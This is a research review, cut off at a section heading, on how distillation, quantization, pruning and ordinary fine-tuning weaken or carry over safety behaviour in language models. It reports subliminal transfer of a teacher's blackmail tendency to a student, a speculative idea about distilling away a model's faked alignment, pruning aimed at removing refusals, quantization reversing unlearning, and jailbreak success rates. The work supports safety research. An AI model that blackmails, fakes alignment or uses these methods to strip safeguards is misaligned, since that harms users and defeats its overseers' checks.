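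The subject of the data may matter too. Askin and colleagues found that everyday prompts passed on more of a harmful trait than mathematics did, though only between related models. Conmy's prompts covered many subjects, and the post mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content among them may be responsible. CTGT's finance problems would contain much less political content.

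The students' earlier training also differed. Conmy's Llama had never been trained as an assistant, so it had to learn its whole manner of answering from Qwen, while GPT-OSS already had its own way of handling political questions. This difference may explain the results, but Conmy's blackmail experiments point the other way. A Gemma model that almost always resorted to blackmail in a test scenario passed none of this behaviour to a Qwen base model, but raised the blackmail rate in NVIDIA's Nemotron, a finished assistant, from about 5% to 26%.

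Students might also behave like their teachers because they come to identify as them. According to *model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, open models fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 often start to identify as GPT or Claude, even when the data contain no model or company names. Conmy tested this explanation on a Qwen student that had learned from Gemma to express distress. When the student was retrained without any answers that mentioned Google or its models, it no longer identified as Gemma but expressed just as much distress.

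For the broadband company, the most important difference may be between general habits and responses to a particular situation. A preference for deleting things, or for putting safety before a goal, can affect small choices in any answer, while a crisis reply depends on a particular kind of message. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a certain phrase appeared. Its students inherited none of this behaviour, though the researchers warn that the teacher had learned it less strongly than the general habit. The censorship that Conmy studied and the French-answering rule that Dubiński and colleagues studied also depended on the subject or wording of the prompt, and both transferred to the students. So conditional behaviour can transfer, but nobody has compared it with a general habit of equal strength.

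### Keeping the refusals a student already has

A student can gain something from its teacher and still stop refusing some requests it used to refuse. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small assistants from larger ones in the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. Half of the training loss came from the reference answers and half from the teacher's full probabilities.

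Distillation raised compliance with harmful requests more when it used the *chat template*, the special markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 12.2% of HarmBench requests before distillation, 39.8% after distillation with the template, and 29.8% after distillation without it. For Qwen2.5-3B, compliance rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the template and hardly changed without it. Gemma-2-2B showed the biggest change on SORRY-Bench, where compliance rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with the template but only to 19.2% without it.

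The teachers were aligned assistants, but copying their probabilities gave the students little protection. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the same students on the reference answers alone, with the markers, Llama complied with 22.5% of HarmBench requests, so adding the teacher made Llama comply with more of them. Qwen's compliance rate was about the same with or without the teacher.

The markers probably matter because they appear around both harmful and harmless requests. Under the gradient formula, this overlap means that training the student to answer harmless prompts with the markers also makes it more likely to answer harmful ones. Changes inside the models fit this account. The refusal direction's cosine similarity to its original fell to between 0.53 and 0.75 after distillation with the markers, but stayed at 0.97 or higher without them.

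Budathoki and colleagues suggest training the student without the chat template and deploying it with the template. This would protect refusals only when the template is used. When they tested the same students without it, compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench had risen from 35.2% to 50.6% in Llama, from 19.9% to 41.0% in Gemma and from 44.9% to 57.7% in Qwen. Anyone who can run the model directly can leave the template out. Training without the template also reduces the benefit of distillation. Llama's score for matching reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8 when trained without the template and to 29.0 when trained with it.

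Some of the Llama results are hard to explain. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's training format matters more than the teacher's. But when only the teacher or only the student used the markers, HarmBench compliance stayed between 11.4% and 13.4%, far below the 29.8% when neither did. Using the markers on half the examples gave 23.1%, also lower than using them on none. The experiments used only one dataset and trained only adapters, so the difference between 39.8% and 29.8% may not be a reliable estimate of the template's effect.

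Tang and Yen's student models are a useful comparison because their refusals varied in strength before distillation, and each learned from a teacher in another model family or generation. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests each student complied with. The first three rows are for runs with the chat template.

| Student | Teacher | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
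| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | General instructions | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | General instructions | 11.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B | Science questions | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Ministral-8B | Qwen3-32B | Science questions | 39.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Science questions | 10.5% | 9.0% |

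Qwen2.5-7B became significantly less safe even though its teacher complied with only 4.5% of these requests. Ministral and Granite did not change significantly on HarmBench, but on SORRY-Bench Ministral's compliance fell from 68.0% to 57.7% and Granite's from 32.7% to 24.6%.

A second teacher, Mistral-Small, helps show where these improvements came from. The original Mistral-Small complied with 54.3% of SORRY-Bench requests, and Qwen3-32B with 29.1%. Ministral hardly improved when it learned from Mistral-Small, so it may well have learned some of its refusals from Qwen. Granite improved by almost the same amount with either teacher, which suggests that its improvement came from the kind of data or training rather than from the teacher.

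### When distilling refusals backfires

The obvious remedy is to add harmful requests to the transfer set and have a well-behaved teacher refuse them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned three assistants on the answers OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 different prompts, some in languages absent from the training data.

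The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts. After training, the students' rates rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, though the change for Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant. All three students also became worse at school mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues partly blame the teacher's more elaborate answers. A judge model classed 57.2% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe while discussing something close to harm. A boundary answer might explain controversial history or work through an unsafe role-play. A student that copies the text may learn to engage with such prompts without learning where the teacher would have stopped. When the researchers removed the boundary answers, the damage shrank and in some cases reversed.

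Tang and Yen saw an even larger failure when they tried to repair their students by fine-tuning them on 5,000 answers from a public safety dataset. HarmBench compliance rose from 21.0% to 60.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 9.0% to 64.5% in Granite. Training on the same prompts with pairs of answers, so that the student learned to prefer the safer one, lowered compliance to 7.0% and 0.5%. Because the prompts were the same, the difference came from how the students learned from the answers. Even after preference training, students of the harm-accepting teacher were less cautious on ManagerBench than students of the original teacher.

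So the broadband company cannot assume that every set of crisis conversations will help. It should read the teacher's replies before training on them, since a reply that discusses the customer's distress thoughtfully but leaves out the crisis line would teach the student to leave it out too.

### Students that start from random weights

All the students so far had already been pretrained, and most were finished assistants. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used untrained students to study *unlearning*, the attempt to remove a capability from a trained model. Existing unlearning methods mostly hide the capability, and a little further training on the relevant subject brings it back.

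In one experiment, they trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone, to represent a model that never learned Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two models behaved almost identically. A randomly initialized student, trained the same way, also learned to match the oracle.

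Neither student showed any knowledge of Korean in its outputs. But when Lee and colleagues trained each student on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one recovered the language quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in an arithmetic experiment where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

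Perfect oracles are rarely available, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers whose capability they had merely suppressed. One suppression method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens whenever its input is Korean. Distilling such a teacher into a student with random weights made the capability much harder to restore, in some cases almost as hard as in a model never trained on the data.

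The teacher's weights still contain most of what it learned about Korean, but the student receives only the teacher's outputs. If the teacher gives every token the same probability after a Korean sentence, those outputs contain no information about Korean grammar or vocabulary. In the digit experiment, by contrast, the teacher's probabilities still contained information about 3s. A student copied from the bilingual model, however, can match the same flat probabilities while its weights keep most of the structure that once produced Korean.

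Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed teacher's weights and repairing them by distillation. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α) · (suppressed model's weights) + α · β · (random noise)

where α sets how much of the old model to erase and β sets the size of the noise. A larger α made the capability harder to restore but the repair longer. At the strongest settings, this matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data at 60–80% of the computing cost. When they applied a milder version to Google's Gemma-2-2B to remove dangerous biological and cyber knowledge, its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. They think this happened because their repair data amounted to only 0.015% of what the model originally trained on.

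That loss suggests that wanted behaviour could disappear too. Damage to the weights affects everything the model can do, and distillation repairs only what the teacher's answers express. If the broadband company trains a student from random weights on billing messages, the student may not learn the crisis reply, for the same reason that Korean was lost. Lee and colleagues tested only unwanted capabilities, so nobody knows how much of such a reply a student would pick up from the teacher's other answers. But the company's teacher can still produce the reply, so the company can add crisis messages to the transfer set and record the answers.

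The company has a better chance of ending up with a student that offers crisis help if the student starts as an aligned assistant. Even if that student stops offering crisis help during distillation, its weights may still contain most of what the behaviour needs, and a few examples might restore it, much as a little Korean text restored the bilingual model's Korean. A student that starts with random weights would have to learn the behaviour from scratch.

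*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by one of the paper's researchers, is more hopeful. If a model only pretends to be aligned, distilling it into a student with new weights might produce a model that really is aligned, because the student would learn the pretence but not the hidden goals behind it. The researcher calls this speculative, and it assumes that hidden traits do not pass between models with different starting weights. Tang and Yen have since shown that they can. Distillation might leave out a hidden goal that never affects the teacher's choice of words but pass on one that changes 2% of the teacher's tokens.

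### The claim that copied models lack safeguards

These experiments are relevant to Anthropic's claim that models copied from Claude without permission are unlikely to keep its safeguards. Fudan University, citing Bloomberg, reports that by early April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect such copying.

Semafor reports that US officials have almost the opposite worry, that Chinese models will spread the Chinese government's worldview or hidden security flaws to the people and companies that use them. It says no solid evidence has confirmed the fear about security flaws. Anthropic's argument assumes that a student doesn't inherit its teacher's good behaviour, whereas the officials' fear, when applied to distilled models, assumes that it does inherit the bad. Nothing in these experiments suggests that distillation favours bad traits over good ones, and Tang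 and Yen's students picked up both caution and recklessness.

The evidence supports a weaker version of Anthropic's claim. Someone who copies Claude's answers about code and mathematics cannot count on getting its refusals as well. CTGT's test supports this indirectly, since it shows that a student can learn a teacher's skill at finance without its political refusals. Semafor argues similarly that if censorship is easy to strip away, other guardrails are too, but CTGT did not test ordinary safety refusals. Budathoki and colleagues also found that copying can weaken refusals the student already had.

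But copied models can still have safeguards. Most of the students in the table above still refused most harmful requests, and one probably gained some refusals from its teacher. The laboratories can also add their own safety training afterwards. An April 2026 evaluation, quoted in Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to dangerous weapons than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. That does not show that distillation was the cause, since less safety training by the developer would produce the same result.

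A company that distils its own model only on coding problems runs the same risk as one that copies a rival's model without permission. A researcher could test Anthropic's claim directly by training one copy of a starting model on Claude's answers and another on an equal amount of similar text from elsewhere. Comparing the two copies' refusals with each other and with the starting model's would show how much refusal behaviour the distillation had added or removed.

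## Compressing a model: what quantization and pruning remove

The broadband company could shrink its existing assistant instead of training a student. That assistant already gives the crisis reply, and most compression methods involve no training that could teach it a different one. The reply can still disappear, because quantization changes nearly every weight and pruning deletes many of them. Several popular methods use only the calibration set to decide which changes are harmless.

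### Rounding to a grid

In its simplest form, quantization rounds to an evenly spaced grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write it as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits, Δ is the grid step and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the block.

If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, four-bit quantization rounds each weight to a multiple of 0.1. Suppose safety training moved one weight in this block from 0.51 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. Eight-bit quantization rounds to multiples of 0.00625, so the two values become 0.5125 and 0.5375, which preserves most of the difference.

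A change smaller than the step can survive rounding if it crosses the midpoint between two grid points. If the weight had moved from 0.54 to 0.56, rounding would have turned a change of 0.02 into one of 0.1. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, a change of 0.03 crosses a midpoint 30% of the time and then becomes 0.1, so the average change over many weights is still 0.03. Rounding therefore erases a small adjustment in most weights and exaggerates it in the rest.

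### Removed knowledge that comes back

Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding can reverse much of the effect of unlearning. They started with models fine-tuned on BBC news or the Harry Potter novels and applied methods designed to remove some of that text while preserving the models' other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning and 83% after 4-bit rounding.

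In one case, a model's score for reproducing passages from the novels fell from 99.8 to 13.0 after unlearning, then rose to 75.6 after 4-bit rounding. The original model scored 85.3 after the same rounding, so 4-bit rounding had undone most of the removal. With 8-bit rounding, the unlearned model scored 12.4.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small learning rates that unlearning methods use to avoid damaging the model. The unlearned weights stay so close to the originals that most round to the same values. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that unlearning changes each weight in an 8-billion-weight Llama model by about 0.000001, while the intervals of a common 4-bit format are about 0.00084 wide. If the weights were evenly spread, only about one in 840 would round to a different value.

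Later methods try to make the removal survive rounding by changing fewer weights by larger amounts. According to *Forgetting That Sticks*, concentrating an update of the same overall size in one weight out of every 10,000 makes each change 100 times larger. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports much better resistance to rounding after perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In one test, this kept the reproduction score nearly the same after rounding (16.6 before, 16.4 after), but the score on related material the model was supposed to keep fell from 46.5 to 35.5.

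Other results are mixed. Unlearning with the method in *KUDA* (2026) mostly held at 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general usefulness at 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), removal of the novels survived 4-bit rounding, but the model's score on questions about the removed news rose 9.4 points to 28.8. A developer who has removed dangerous knowledge therefore has to test the compressed model for it, even if the full-precision model passed.

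### How the calibration text guides rounding

Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use a calibration set to reduce the damage from rounding. Monaco, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Matters*, summarize both. Let X be the inputs that reach a layer while the model reads the calibration text, W the layer's weights and Ŵ their rounded versions. GPTQ looks for rounded weights that keep

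‖WX − ŴX‖²

small, so that the layer's outputs on this text barely change. Errors that would appear only on other text do not count.

AWQ scales up the weights that receive large inputs on the calibration text before rounding them. Doubling the two versions of the weight, 0.51 and 0.54, gives 1.02 and 1.08, which round to 1.0 and 1.1 on the same grid. Halving the inputs to compensate makes these weights act like 0.5 and 0.55, so the change from safety training survives. If the calibration text rarely activates that input, AWQ may leave the weight unscaled, and both versions would again round to 0.5.

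Neither AWQ nor GPTQ solved the unlearning problem. On the news data, one unlearned model's reproduction score rose from 14.1 to 33.8 with plain rounding, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ. Zhang and colleagues note that the calibration text was general and unrelated to the removed articles.

### Why pruning can remove a large weight and keep a small one

The pruning method Wanda gives each weight the score

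|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where W_ij connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input j over the calibration tokens. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores.

Suppose the calibration text has 1,000 tokens. A weight of 0.9 multiplies a feature that is 1 on one token and 0 on the rest, so it scores 0.9 × √1 = 0.9. A weight of 0.1 multiplies a feature that is always 1, so it scores 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2. Wanda therefore removes the larger weight first. This is sensible for the calibration text as a whole, but if the rare feature indicates that a customer may be suicidal, the model loses its strongest response to that feature.

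The larger weight would score higher than the smaller one only if its feature were active on more than 1 token in 81, or about 1.2% of the text. A typical calibration set has 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. About 5,200 random customer messages of 50 tokens each would fill it, and there would be about a 90% chance that none of them is a crisis message. To keep the larger weight, the company would need to include at least 65 crisis messages, and more if the feature is active on only some of their tokens.

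Real networks are less fragile than this example suggests, because a crisis reply also depends on features that ordinary messages activate. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much safety depends on weights that ordinary text does not need. They scored the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat for importance twice, once on harmful requests followed by refusals and once on ordinary instructions. Then they removed weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions.

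Removing less than 3% of the weights, chosen because they mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%. The model's average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before the removal. Accuracy fell to about 35% when the top-ranked weights for refusals were removed without sparing those that ordinary instructions also needed. Many of the weights behind refusals therefore also matter for general ability.

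Wei and colleagues chose these weights deliberately. An ordinary pruning run would not remove exactly the same set, but one calibrated only on ordinary text is likely to remove some of them. In another test, Wei and colleagues instead removed the weights that scored lowest on the refusal data. Safety improved slightly and accuracy stayed above 50%, whereas removing a random 10% of the weights weakened safety and pushed accuracy below 50%. This suggests that a calibration set containing refusals can protect the weights that safety depends on, at least in this model.

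### What pruned image networks forget

Early evidence that compression harms some inputs far more than others came from image recognition. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each pruning level, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed the smallest weights during training and checked whether accuracy on each class changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

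| Weights removed or format | Overall accuracy | Classes changed disproportionately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |
| 8-bit integers only | 76.5% | 119 |

At the 5% significance level used for each class, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would appear to change by chance. The result for 30% pruning is therefore only slightly above what chance would produce, while the results at higher pruning levels are more than slightly above it. Some of the affected classes did better than average, though the losses were larger than the gains.

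Hooker and colleagues then looked for images whose most common predicted label differed between the pruned and unpruned networks. At 90% pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test set. Even the unpruned networks classified only about 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 participants, 59% of these images showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images, and 44% required a fine distinction, such as between rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9%.

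About a fifth of the affected images had wrong or inadequate labels, so some of the changes were not real losses. The rest more closely resemble the crisis message hidden in a billing complaint, which also contains two subjects and depends on a subtle cue. Pruning might do less damage to a model's ability to recognize an explicit statement of suicidal intent.

### Bias at lower precision and higher sparsity

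Rath and Maliakkal tested in two studies whether compression makes language models more likely to rely on stereotypes. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), they used 12,148 questions about people from different social groups and asked each one five times at each of five levels of precision. The accompanying text never contains enough information to answer, so the correct choice is always "unknown". In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), they repeated the test with three pruning methods, including Wanda.

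The table covers only questions on which the uncompressed model never chose the stereotyped answer in five attempts. It shows the share of those questions on which the compressed model chose it at least once.

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Wanda, 30% removed | Wanda, 50% removed | Wanda, 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 6.7% | 41.1% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 47.8% |
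| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | – | 0.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% |

Rath and Maliakkal describe these as new biases, which is a little too strong, because a model that gives a stereotyped answer 10% of the time has a 59% chance of never doing so in five attempts. But the 8-bit models were probably almost identical to the originals, and fewer than 1% of their answers changed in this way, so chance differences between samples explain little of the increase at 3 bits.

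Quantization mainly made the models answer "unknown" less often. Between full precision and 3 bits, the average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, while the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. On questions that the models had always answered with the stereotype, however, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71%. Overall bias still rose because far more questions had unbiased answers to begin with.

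The pruning results varied more between models. Removing half of Mistral's weights with Wanda raised its share of stereotyped answers from 28.2% to 51.9%, although its perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5%. The same treatment left Gemma at 6.5% and Phi at about 14%. With 70% of the weights removed, all three models were much more biased, but Gemma's and Phi's perplexity had more than quadrupled, so people would be unlikely to deploy them.

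Rath and Maliakkal argue that Wanda is especially risky because the pruned model still writes fluently. Their best evidence is Mistral with 50% of its weights pruned. Phi is evidence against their argument, because removing half of its weights by size alone brought its share of stereotyped answers to about a third, the rate expected from random guessing. In the same study, setting individual weights to zero saved no storage or running time on Apple computers, so a company could accept the risk without gaining anything.

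### Refusals can weaken, strengthen or stay the same

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that 4-bit rounding did not consistently reduce refusals in three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. If rounding simply reversed safety training, all three would have refused less. In one test, Kaya forced the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and measured how often the model continued it. In another, Kaya gave the models 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past refusals.

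Rounding to 4 bits increased how often Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful answer, from 18.0% to 24.2%. Kaya's own labels, which also counted replies that had only begun to comply, showed an increase of 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with the jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

To find out why, Kaya added other errors of the same size to the original weights. Some were the real rounding errors shuffled within each block of weights, some were random noise, and some were the real rounding errors with every sign reversed. The table shows the change in compliance from the original model, in percentage points, on the test where each model had shifted.

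| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | failed build | −5.2 |
| 4-bit Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The shuffled and random errors had little effect on average, though individual versions moved compliance by several points in either direction. So the changes came from the particular rounding errors in each build, which also explains how two auditors can honestly report different results for the same model if they test different 4-bit files. Even half of Llama's rounding error reduced compliance by 5.8 points, while hardly changing how well the model predicted ordinary replies.

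The choice of method can matter much more than it did here. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), seven of eleven models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ lost about 12 to 68 points of refusal while keeping their general quality. According to Kaya, none of that study's Q4_K_M builds changed refusal by more than three points. Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format, uses about 5 bits per weight once its scales are included. The extra bits don't fully explain the smaller changes, because another build of Qwen2.5-3B with 5 bits per weight still became 4.1 points more compliant.

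Developers can round a model's cache as well as its weights. The cache holds the intermediate results that the model stores, while generating text, for the tokens it has already read. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured how often models refused 320 harmful requests with a rounded cache. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% before rounding, 65.0% with a 4-bit cache, 76.6% with 3 bits and 34.7% with 2 bits. Gemma-2-9B refused between 71% and 74% down to 3 bits, but only 13.4% with 2 bits.

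The company's safest choice is 8-bit weights, if they fit in memory. Four-bit weights are reasonable if the company tests the exact file it will deploy and compares several quantization methods. At 3 bits and below, damage is more common and often much larger.

### When fewer harmful answers are not a safety gain

Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, but its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 points. Its lower compliance therefore did not mean it had become better at recognizing harm. A compressed assistant that refuses more often might turn away a customer who asks for help in unusual words.

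Compression can also make a model look safer when the model tries to comply with a harmful request and fails. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three models that write out their reasoning before answering. Discarding most of the stored cache cut one 8-billion-weight model's average harmfulness rating from 2.92 to 0.78 on a set of jailbreak prompts, but its score on a mathematics competition also fell, from 47% to 20%. When they counted refusals separately from failed attempts, they found that this kind of compression had increased the failures and sometimes reduced the refusals.

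QwQ-32B kept its reasoning ability after compression. After 4-bit GPTQ quantization or pruning 25% of its weights, it did at least as well as the uncompressed model on one of the two mathematics tests, but its harmfulness rating rose slightly, from 3.46 to about 3.6. Each jailbreak test used only 50 prompts, so differences this small may not be reliable.

### Choosing the calibration text

If the calibration text determines what compression preserves, adding crisis messages to it should help preserve how the model responds to them. Most studies that change only this text measure capability, so their evidence on safety is indirect.

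Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, compressed models for financial tasks using calibration text from encyclopedia articles, web pages or financial examples, with almost the same number of tokens each time. The choice of text usually made little difference under quantization. Pruning lowered accuracy on numerical questions by more than 40 points, and using financial examples recovered much of the loss. Replacing one kind of general text with another gave no consistent improvement. Ye and colleagues conclude that specialized calibration text is worth preparing when compression has badly damaged performance on the task.

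*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found larger effects from the choice of calibration data under quantization as well. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3-8B scored 31.2% on mathematics after calibration on encyclopedia text and 36.9% after calibration on mathematics questions. Calibration on programming questions raised its programming score from 34.8% to 39.3% but lowered its mathematics score to 29.8%. Adding crisis messages to the calibration data could therefore displace text that helps preserve another capability.

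More varied calibration text alone is unlikely to be enough. *Frequency Matters* selected calibration examples to cover as many different words as possible, which improved average task scores by only 0.6 to 0.9 points over random selection. Monaco et al., Ye et al. and He et al. did not measure safety.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured safety in *Q-resafe*, but most of the methods they tested also fine-tuned the model on the examples. Before compression, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests. After 4-bit compression with the AQLM method, it complied with 18.5% when the ten examples were harmless and 77.4% when they contained harmful requests and answers. When a compression method also trains on the examples, the company therefore has to check their answers as carefully as it would for distillation.

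Another approach leaves the calibration text alone and changes what compression tries to preserve. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, compressed both the weights and the activations to 4 bits using 128 samples of encyclopedia text. Their method minimizes

D(aligned‖compressed) − α · D(pretrained‖compressed)

where each D is a KL divergence and α is 0.75. The first term keeps the compressed model close to the aligned one on its most likely tokens. The second pushes it away from the model as it was before alignment, using the tokens on which the aligned and pretrained models differ most. The encyclopedia text contains no refusals, but alignment has slightly changed the model's probabilities on it, and the method tries to preserve those changes.

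For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on a set of safety questions to 60.1%, compared with 57.5% for the best existing method and 62.6% before compression. The gain was less than one point for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. Wee and colleagues did not use these scores to show that rare behaviours survive, and the scores do not directly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or offers crisis help. *Q-realign* (2026) targets safety more directly by using both harmful and harmless inputs during quantization to restore safety that earlier fine-tuning had weakened.

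The company should therefore include crisis messages with the teacher's replies in its calibration set, at a much higher rate than they naturally occur, and keep separate ones for testing. This takes little extra work, though the evidence that it works is strongest for pruning. The company should also compare the result with a build calibrated only on ordinary messages, because the extra examples might protect the crisis reply while making other behavior worse.

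More drastic pruning usually requires retraining, and the retraining data then matter too. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing whole layers from small models lowered their refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. One Qwen model originally refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining on a mixture that included safety data restored both kinds of refusal. Retraining without safety data left it refusing 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

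## Continuing to train on ordinary data: how refusals and other rare behaviour fade

The broadband company could also keep its current assistant and fine-tune it on a few thousand recent conversations, for example to teach it a new billing system. This seems like the option least likely to disturb the crisis reply, because the assistant already gives that reply, it keeps its full size and precision, and nothing in the new data contradicts the reply.

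In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning aligned chat models on harmless data made them comply with more harmful requests. They suggested that the models might forget their safety training, or that training to be helpful might work against earlier training to be harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues write that Qi's team did not test the first explanation. They tested it themselves and also measured the loss of refusals in a wide range of newer models.

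### How large the loss is

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with LoRA adapters on five harmless datasets, using 1,600 examples per run. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, Code-Alpaca contains programming instructions, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The table shows the lowest and highest share of harmful requests that each model complied with across its runs.

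| Model | Before | Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 2.8–3.5% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–25.0% | 22.6–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 4.5–5.9% | 1.7–4.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 24.3–35.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% | 1.0–1.4% |
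| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | 0.3–0.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 1.0–2.1% | 0.3–2.8% |

Training on the instruction datasets raised compliance in every run. Training on maths or medical questions changed it by at most a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B after maths. When Cao and colleagues asked how to rob a bank, the original Llama and the version trained on maths refused, while the version trained on Alpaca began to list steps.

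Training all the weights weakened refusals more than training an adapter did. On the instruction datasets, it raised compliance to 53.5–84.4% in Llama and 40.6–70.8% in Qwen3-8B. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart in compliance, and sometimes as much as 26, so one good result is weak evidence that a recipe is safe.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an even larger loss from far less data. They trained all the weights of two models on 100 Alpaca examples, which took about 25 updates. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they first trained Llama on 256 extra safety examples, its attack success rate fell to 0%, but the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7%.

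Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are much more fragile than knowledge. The Qwen result supports this, because the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. But Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in only 25 updates, which suggests that the training was too harsh for that model in general.

With a LoRA adapter, the same 100 examples left both models slightly safer, at 2.4% and 4.5%. After 5,000 examples, the rate rose to 44.8% for Llama but only 9.1% for Qwen. An adapter can therefore delay the loss without preventing it. The broadband company's conversations are probably closer to general instructions than to exam questions, so the maths results offer it little reassurance.

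### Erased or disconnected

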